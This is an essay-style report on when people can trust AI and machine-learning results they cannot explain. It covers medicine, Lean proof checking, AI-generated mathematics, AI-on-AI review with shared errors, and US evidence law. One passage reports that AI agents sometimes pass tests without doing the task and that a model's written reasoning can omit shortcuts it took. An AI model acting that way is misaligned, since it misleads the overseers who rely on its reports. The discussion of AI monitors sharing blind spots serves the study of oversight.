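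London adds that doctors have harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although many of them had a plausible theory behind them. So a plausible explanation of how a treatment should work is much weaker evidence than a test of whether it does. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic tools because nobody can explain it, the hospital will misdiagnose more patients, and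 the explanation it relied on instead may be false.

He thinks doctors should have more than a good score before they trust a tool. In his view, regulators should limit each tool to the specific tasks it has been tested on, and hospitals should compare it with existing practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, then keep rechecking it as conditions change.

These conditions matter because the evidence for lithium differs from the evidence for most predictive models. A randomized trial assigns a drug by chance, so it can show that taking the drug makes people better, even if nobody knows how. A model's good performance on old hospital records shows only that it can pick out the patients who did badly. "Knowing why" therefore covers both whether one thing causes another and by what mechanism. London's examples show that doctors can often do without knowing the mechanism, but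 not that they can do without knowing what causes what.

Other critics of London's view focus on what doctors owe their patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI behind it is reliable. Chan would let doctors use such systems only for patients whose situation is dire, or where the doctor can confirm the answer independently, as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's correction. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when hospitals decide who gets scarce care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that families often dispute a decision to end treatment because nobody has been open with them about the reasons, though it also considers whether better accuracy could make up for that.

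These critics could have a point even if London is right about accuracy. A family may want reasons even when reasons would not have changed the outcome. The definition of erosion used so far is checking less than the whole loss justifies. It leaves out the family's wish for reasons unless being denied an explanation counts as a loss.

### Can a reliable process justify a belief?

Scientists faced a similar problem before chatbots, because a computer simulation of an epidemic or the climate has far more steps than anyone could check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps of its justification. If people had to follow every step before believing a result, they could believe almost no simulation results.

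Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's analogy, a good espresso from a reliable machine is a reason to expect another tomorrow, while a good one from an unreliable machine was just luck. Similarly, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without following its steps.

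They list four grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable. All four are harder to establish for a language model:

| Ground for trust | What scientists do | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements | It has no equations that define the right answer, so only the comparison with reality is left |
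| Robustness | See whether differently built models agree | Models that learned from similar text can share an error |
| Track record | Look at past successes and failures | Success on one kind of question may not carry over to another |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists to judge the results | A specialist in a hurry may judge the answer by how it reads |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge alone a weak ground for trusting a result, and verification and validation stronger grounds. They think their approach could extend to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. For a language model, measured error rates on a well-defined task would be a good start, but someone who trusts a chatbot because it usually sounds right has none of these grounds.

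Durán and Formanek also set a stricter standard than Goldman, who didn't require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. They expect scientists to give reasons for trusting their methods, including the methods they use to test other methods, but admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In their account, trust can rest on evidence about the process that produced a claim, while Hardwig's chain of trust ended with someone who had evidence for the claim itself.

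*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes having reasons for a belief from relying on a reliable source. Someone who has worked through a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can see why it must be true. A builder who uses the theorem to lay out a square corner relies on other people having done so. Both have good grounds for believing it, but only the first could find a mistake in the proof or tell which assumptions it needs. Those abilities are lost when nobody has the evidence for the claim itself.

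Hila thinks a society needs both kinds of justification, from reasons and from reliable sources. Commuters can cross a bridge without knowing any engineering because engineers know the reasons for their standards and can revise them when materials or evidence change. So people have two duties, to work from reasons in their own field and to judge the reliability of their sources in other fields. By this standard, an engineer may accept a diagnosis from a doctor she judges reliable, but she shouldn't accept an AI tool's load calculation without knowing the reasons behind it.

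Hila fears that a reliable chatbot will remove the incentive to learn the reasons. If enough specialists stop learning them, errors will spread because fewer people can correct them, and later AI systems will learn from worse material. This is a prediction, and the experiments on programmers' learning gave it only mixed support. Hila's premise that language models only pass on knowledge people have already justified is also out of date, because AI systems have since found new mathematical proofs, some of which computers have checked step by step. The worry about people still applies, because if no mathematician understands a proof, mathematicians still don't know the reasons for the result, even if the proof is correct.

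### What if there is no simple theory?

The writer David Weinberger (2019), in *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, argues that people will have to stop insisting on always understanding how things happen. His reason, given in the Aeon essay *Our world is a black box: predictable but not understandable*, is that much of the world may be too intricate for any theory a person could grasp. He imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that predicts arthritis, but only if 50 other items in the patient's health record have particular values, which depend on one another. Nobody could state this as a useful rule, yet a model could use it to make good predictions. If so, the model is hard to understand because the body is, and insisting on a theory would mean giving up the prediction without gaining an explanation.

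Some phenomena may well have no simple theory, and human metabolism, which Weinberger mentions, is a plausible candidate. But such a phenomenon looks just like one whose theory nobody has found yet. An opaque model can succeed with either, so its success doesn't show whether a simple theory exists.

### The pneumonia model

A medical project from the 1990s shows what can go wrong when an accurate model comes without an explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and protect low-risk patients from the dangers of a hospital stay.

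The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations are very hard to follow. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody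 could see it in them.

Some invented numbers show how serious the mistake could have been. Suppose that 110 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients die, which is close to the real rate. Of every 1,000 who also have asthma, 50 die if treated in intensive care, but 200 would die if sent home. A model that puts the risk for asthma patients at 5% matches the records exactly and ranks these patients as safer than average. If the hospital therefore sends 1,000 of them home, 150 more people die. Tests on past patients would not reveal the error, because those patients had received intensive care too.

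The records and the decision involve different probabilities:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 20%

The hospital needs the second, which the model doesn't estimate. Ten times as many records of the same kind would make its estimate of the first more precise but provide no information about the second.

The researchers could have corrected how the neural networks treated asthma, but they abandoned the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could easily correct it by changing one number.

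Later work supported their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It again rated asthma patients as low risk, along with people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease as well, but nobody knew because the readable rules of the 1990s didn't include them.

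London interprets the case differently. He says the model correctly predicted how likely patients were to die under standard care, and could even have helped doctors find patients who needed more than that. The mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. With fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

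He is right that the researchers could have avoided the trap without reading the model, by asking what their data could support. But asking that question also takes some understanding, in this case of how hospitals treat asthma patients. Even fuller records might not have been enough. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records would contain no asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with, and if only the mildest cases were treated at home, home treatment would look safer than it was. The trials that London recommends would have exposed the problem, but possibly only after patients had died, whereas reading the rule exposed it before anyone was at risk.

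The case also shows the problem with Weinberger's suggestion. The pattern could be explained in one sentence, but the explanation depended on the care patients received, which wasn't among the 46 items recorded for each patient. Anyone who had taken the neural networks' success as a sign that pneumonia was too complex to understand would have stopped looking for an explanation.

### Models that people can read

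In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow, for decisions that can seriously harm people. Many developers instead build an opaque model and add a second program to explain its decisions. Rudin considers these explanations unreliable, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases.

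An explanation can also agree with a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model made them. A model that predicts who will be arrested again may use only age and criminal history. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a second program built to explain the model could reproduce most of its predictions from race and wrongly report race as the reason. Rudin also shows an image classifier whose "explanation" highlights nearly the same parts of a photo as evidence for a Siberian husky and as evidence for a flute.

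Rudin calls it a myth that developers must give up accuracy to get a model people can understand, at least for data made up of meaningful items such as age or test results. Many developers accept opaque models because they believe in this trade-off. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is no more accurate than three simple rules about age and past crimes. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped much more, because they let the team find and fix problems in the data.

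The pneumonia data support the same conclusion. Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. That gain of 0.014 is most of the roughly 0.02 advantage the neural networks had over logistic regression on the same data. Where a readable model is just as accurate, London and Rudin have little to disagree about, since London objects to giving up accuracy. They still differ when the opaque model is clearly better, though Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes case that needed an opaque model.

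Her argument applies less well to generative AI. Courts could replace COMPAS with three rules, but no short list of rules can draft a brief or write a program. People who use AI for such work have to check the output itself, and even an imperfect explanation can help them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction* (2026) gives an example from software, where a model that flags risky changes becomes more useful when it also highlights where to look. The highlighting may not show how the model reached its prediction, but programmers can read those lines and judge whether something is wrong.

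People can also read a model without knowing why the patterns in it occur. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model still rests on correlations. It shows the risk of death jumping at about age 67 and again at 86, and they can't tell whether the jumps reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible.

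### Mistaking prediction for understanding

Zittrain's balance sheet can list only the debts that people know they have. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who use AI will often think they understand more than they do. In experiments they cite, people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher if they were told that scientists understood it, even though they were given no explanation. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge. Among scientists, one form of this illusion is the "prediction–explanation fallacy", which is treating a model built for prediction as a description of how the data came about. A doctor who concluded from the pneumonia records that asthma protects people would be making this mistake.

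Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions that can affect a whole field. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe that a tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. The first illusion has a precedent in social science. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on self-report questionnaires and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online. If AI makes prediction much easier than explanation, researchers could similarly come to do less theoretical work without anyone deciding that they should.

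Most of this evidence comes from outside AI-assisted research, and the problem is older than AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that precise models that predict well strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on their essay, replies that some illusions are avoidable and that outsourcing thinking to a language model makes those more likely.

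An opaque model might even be safer than a persuasive theory in this respect. The surgeons who removed too much tissue had an explanation and were wrong, whereas someone who knows that nobody understands a model has a reason to keep testing it. Chatbots remove much of this advantage because they can give fluent reasons with every answer. A user may then feel they understand an answer that has been neither tested nor soundly explained.

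### When a result is enough

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives three reasons why a model may predict well. It may have found a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accidental pattern in its training data. These hold up differently:

| What the model has found | Similar new cases | Changed conditions | Someone acts to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
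| An accidental pattern | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A stable correlation | Works | May fail | May fail |
| A real cause | Works | Works while the cause still operates | Works if the action affects the cause |

Testing on similar new cases exposes accidental patterns but can't separate correlations from causes, so a result is enough on its own when that difference doesn't matter, or when a mistake would show up soon and do little damage. Reading handwritten addresses on letters is a good example because handwriting changes slowly, misdirected letters soon turn up, and the post office can send them on. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says researchers essentially developed machine learning for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition, and argues that high-stakes decisions need very different treatment.

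Stable conditions, quick feedback and reversible harm need to occur together. Quick feedback doesn't help a patient who has died, and a reversible mistake can do damage for years if nobody notices it. Releasing software in stages meets all three requirements for many ordinary faults, but not for a security flaw that attackers find two years later. Sending pneumonia patients home meets none of them reliably, because the decision changes the conditions under which the model learned.

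People who want to intervene need to know what their action will cause. They may not need to know the mechanism if they can run a randomized trial, as lithium shows. Knowing the mechanism is more valuable under new conditions, because nobody can run a trial under conditions that don't exist yet. An engineer designing a longer bridge than anyone has built can't rely on the record of shorter ones, but can calculate how the forces will grow.

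Assigning blame requires an answer about a particular case. Suppose an asthma patient dies at home after a hospital followed the model. The model's average accuracy doesn't settle whether this patient would have lived in intensive care, which is the kind of question a court would have to answer. People may also need to know the reasons for a decision to contest or correct it. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to factor in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and any who don't can't correct for it.

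Not everyone who relies on a result needs to understand it, but where understanding is needed, someone responsible for the result must have it. An engineer can reasonably use an AI tool's calculation for a standard beam if independent tests show that the tool is reliable for beams of that kind. If the beam is made of a new material, there are no such tests to rely on, and the first sign of a mistake may be a crack ten years later, so someone has to know why the calculation is right before construction starts.

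## Can machines do the checking?

If a computer can do in seconds a check that used to take an engineer an afternoon, people can check far more, and AI could raise standards instead of eroding them. This is the best reply to the critics, and it has largely proved true in mathematics.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians depend on each other's results much as Hardwig's physicists did. None can personally verify everything they use, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Referees read proofs before journals publish them, but they miss mistakes. In formal proof checking, a computer tests every step of a proof. The most popular program for this is Lean, which dates from 2013.

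Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's programming language, and then the proof, broken down into very basic steps. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier results. As Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, users have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, who could be a professor or a chatbot. Lean would accept a valid proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 but reject one that cancels the sixes, because no rule allows that step.

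Until recently, translating proofs into Lean was slow work for specialists. In May 2026 Meta released what it presented as AI translations of 26 textbooks, but they were full of errors. By September, Anthropic's AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. Axiom reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Lean certifies proofs to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

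### Proving the right statement

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what the mathematician intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

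This mistake would soon be noticed, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. The ternary Goldbach conjecture says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's proof runs to more than 500 pages and now has a formal version. Suppose someone had mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number. Every odd number N could then be written as 1 + 1 + (N − 2), and Lean would accept this one-line proof.

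People therefore still have to read the statement, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof. For one AI-assisted release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But some statements depend on many definitions. Axiom's version of the classification theorem needs about 5,600 lines of them, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

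AI has begun to write the formal statements too. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* describes a set of 68 open problems and warns that the 18 statements written by AI may contain errors. If AI writes both the statement and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect both, as it can when AI writes a program and its tests.

A proof can also be rigged by adding an axiom that assumes the result to be proved. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, the tool checks that the proof establishes the same statement as a reference file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The kernel may have bugs, and developers found one in 2026, so Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel.

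### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error in proofs written as Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts came with such code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

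But the Lean code didn't settle everything about the other manuscripts. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still hadn't been checked for this, although Xena's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

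"Checked in Lean" may mean that a computer has verified the whole result, or only a minor part of it. Readers who don't ask which statement Lean checked may be relying on a check that never happened.

### What a certificate leaves out

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model, and that the proof has a complete Lean version.

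Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He says he believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had gone through it and understood it. A certificate would have been especially useful in 2019, when he blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

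In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organized the proof around four main steps and related each one to earlier work. They accepted weaker numerical bounds than the original proof gives so that the main ideas would stand out. These experts would have had no reason to do this if they had wanted only to know that the theorem was true.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston (1994) argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer proof that four colours are enough for any map caused controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result, and that people still wanted a proof they could understand. He compared them to someone who prints out the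 first 10,000 primes and then realizes they didn't really want a list of answers.

Thurston had also seen answers arrive too quickly. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought that many interesting questions remained, and that people left because his papers were hard to learn from and they saw little credit left to earn.

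OpenAI's release could have a similar effect in many fields at once. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. The proof has a Lean certificate, but her husband, Aaronson, reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. At that point, hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the new proofs.

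Thurston's essay fits the present situation imperfectly. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized him for never fully publishing a proof. Thurston was defending an understanding that wasn't fully written down, whereas these AI proofs are fully written down but few people understand them. He also called formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being, but predicted that programs like Lean would become standard tools. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned him against generalizing from his own extraordinary ability to what other mathematicians need.

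What people plan to do with a theorem also matters. A certified theorem is safer to use without understanding its proof than most of the unexplained results Zittrain calls intellectual debt, because it is guaranteed to hold whenever its stated conditions are met. An engineer who understands the statement knows when the theorem applies, even if she hasn't followed the proof. But she doesn't know which ideas made the proof work, or whether the result would still hold if she dropped one of the conditions.

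The ideas in a proof can be worth more than the theorem. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas that made the actual proof important. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) likewise expects that mathematicians who understood OpenAI's new proofs would find many uses for the ideas, some of them practical. He allows that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. If that works, progress will depend less on human understanding, and the case for pursuing that understanding will rest more on people wanting it.

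One recent paper shows how people and AI can divide the work. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old open problem about finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. The best earlier method was already so close to linear time that few users would notice the difference in speed. Much of the paper's value therefore lies in explaining how to close the gap, and the researchers contributed directly to that by simplifying and clarifying the work.

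### Tests and citation checkers

Formal proof can also work for software. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Here, too, a proof shows only that the program meets the stated requirement. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it.

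Tests are the only check on most software, and the security company Gray Swan reported in December 2026 that AI agents sometimes pass them without doing the task. Google reported in October 2026 that a model's written reasoning can leave out the shortcuts it took, so reading an agent's account of its work may not expose the problem.

Citation checkers, like the legal ones described earlier, are better at confirming that a source exists than at judging whether it supports a claim. A real source can also be unreliable for reasons that aren't in its text. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three. A checker that only confirmed that these papers exist would have approved them,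 but it could easily look up retractions as well.

False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 citations are false and that the database is missing 3% of the genuine ones. The checker will flag all 10 false citations and about 30 genuine ones, so three in four warnings will be wrong. If AI tools improve until only one citation in 1,000 is false, about 30 of the 31 warnings will be wrong. Users who have learned to dismiss the warnings may then dismiss the correct one too.

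### When the checker shares the writer's errors

The easiest check to set up is to have a second AI model review the first one's work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this as a default way of overseeing AI. How well it works depends on which errors the second model misses. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and m is the share of those errors that the checker misses, then

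share of outputs still wrong after the check = e × m

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the checker misses 20% of those, 1% of all outputs are undetected errors. If the checker tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes the writer makes and misses 80%, the figure is 4%. The checker could score equally well on a general test in both cases, because such a test doesn't concentrate on this writer's mistakes.

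Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more checkers. Suppose again that 5% of outputs are wrong and each checker misses 20% of the errors. In the last column below, every checker misses the same 15% of the errors, and their misses among the remaining errors are independent.

| AI checkers | Still wrong if all misses are independent | Still wrong if 15% of errors fool every model |
|---|---|---|
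| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.76% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.75% |

Two extra checkers remove nearly all of the remaining errors if each checker misses errors independently, but only a quarter if the checkers tend to miss the same ones. In that second case, a hundred more checkers would make almost no further difference, but users would see several models approve each output and might well feel more confident.

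### How much do models' errors overlap?

Different models seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain part of the shortfall, but the 87% figure suggests that shared errors are the main cause.

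Using a model from another company to do the checking may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that pick the better of two answers, and found that judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. More accurate judges weren't necessarily more independent either. When researchers counted each judge's vote as separate evidence, up to 28% of comparisons showed a significant difference between two systems that disappeared once the researchers allowed for shared errors.

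Checking with a different kind of AI doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialized grading models they were compared with. The researchers couldn't separate the possible causes, which include similar training and disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades. If those people disagreed, some of the "errors" may be defensible judgments, and the real overlap in errors could be smaller.

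*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The average of n equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation r is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

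independent ones. By this formula the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Shared errors can also be impossible to see from the answers alone. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, two models judged the same claims. A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, and a checker can notice this without knowing the right answer. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself. Examining the models' internal workings didn't solve the problem, because the errors found there overlapped at least as much and were harder to detect.

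None of these studies directly measured m, the share of one model's mistakes that another misses when reviewing its work. In most of them, the models answered the same questions separately. A reviewer can concentrate on finding faults, which is easier, but it also sees the writer's answer and may be persuaded by it, so the overlap may be larger or smaller in practice. A reviewer should share fewer of the writer's errors if it consults something other than its own training, for instance by opening a cited judgment, running the program or measuring a beam. Lean's kernel is an extreme case, because it applies fixed rules regardless of how plausible a theorem sounds.

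### When a cheap check replaces a better one

Even a poor check can be worth making if it costs almost nothing, but it can do harm by making a better check seem unnecessary. The engineer in the earlier example has a check of her own that costs $200 and finds nine in ten errors, and she pays $2,000 of the $10,000 loss from each error that gets through. If the AI tool that drafts the calculations is wrong 12% of the time, her check saves her $216 on average, so she makes it.

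Suppose a $2 AI reviewer then becomes available, and she runs it first. If it misses 80% of the errors, 9.6% of the calculations are still wrong. Her own check would now save her only about $173, so she stops checking the calculations herself.

| What the engineer does | Calculations that go out wrong | Average cost to her | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the work herself, with no AI reviewer | 1.2% | $224 | $320 |
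| Relies on an AI reviewer that misses 20% of errors | 2.4% | $50 | $242 |
| Relies on an AI reviewer that misses 80% of errors | 9.6% | $194 | $962 |

The engineer spends less on checking with either reviewer, but the one that shares the writer's blind spots triples her total cost. With the better reviewer, more errors get through than before, yet her total cost falls because checking is so much cheaper. Whether cheaper checking helps or harms can therefore depend on how much the reviewer's blind spots overlap with the writer's, even when the engineer knows all the numbers and acts sensibly.

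Her firm could estimate the overlap by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the AI's calculations for errors and counting how many of those errors the AI reviewer also caught. A sample of 200 calculations would contain about 24 errors. The better reviewer would miss about 5 and the worse one about 19, so even a small audit would usually distinguish them. Planting known errors would be quicker, but they might not be the ones that both models overlook.

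## Should a court accept a result that nobody can explain?

An engineering firm can check 200 of a tool's calculations before deciding how far to trust it. A court usually sees a single result, such as a damages figure or a match between two faces, presented by a side that wants to win. American judges have a test for deciding whether a jury should hear such evidence, but courts developed it for human experts, who can explain how they reached an opinion and answer questions about it.

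### How American courts test experts

In 1923 a federal appeals court excluded the results of an early lie-detector test because scientists didn't generally accept the method. That decision, Frye v. United States, set the usual American test for scientific evidence for decades, and some states, including New York, still use it. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced it in the federal courts with Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. Federal judges now have to examine an expert's method themselves. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

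Daubert interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which now sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. The side offering the expert must show that all four requirements are more likely than not met. Since 1999 the same rule has covered engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

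An expert can meet these requirements without knowing why a method works. A psychiatrist could testify, based on trials, that lithium stabilizes mood. But experts can't just ask the court to take their word for it. The official note to Rule 702 says that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion.

Judges also don't try to exclude every mistaken opinion. Under Daubert, the ways to challenge weak but admissible testimony are cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to the jury. The opposing lawyer can ask an expert what she ignored, who is paying her, and why she said something different in an earlier case.

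### Where software escapes the test

If an expert uses AI to form an opinion, Rule 702 applies and the expert has to defend the tool. The difficulty arises when nobody testifies as an expert. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives the example of someone who presents a facial-recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). A party can also file a certificate saying that a result came from a particular program, but the program may still have been wrong.

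Cross-examining the person who ran the system achieves little. Questioning a chatbot wouldn't solve the problem either, because its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe how it produced that answer. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the invented Varghese decision was real, it replied that it was, and it might have given the same answer in court.

Under the rule against hearsay, a witness generally can't repeat what someone else said outside court as proof that it is true, because the other side can't question that person. Furman's committee thought this rule probably didn't apply to AI, since the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. In a forthcoming article, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin draws the opposite conclusion and would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. According to the abstract, published in *Bellin on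 Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

This would stop the police officer without requiring a new procedure for experts. Hearsay law has many exceptions for statements that judges have reason to trust, so some AI output would reach the jury anyway. Bellin's proposal changes the starting point, but judges would still need evidence of reliability to decide which programs deserve an exception.

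### Proposed Rule 707 and its critics

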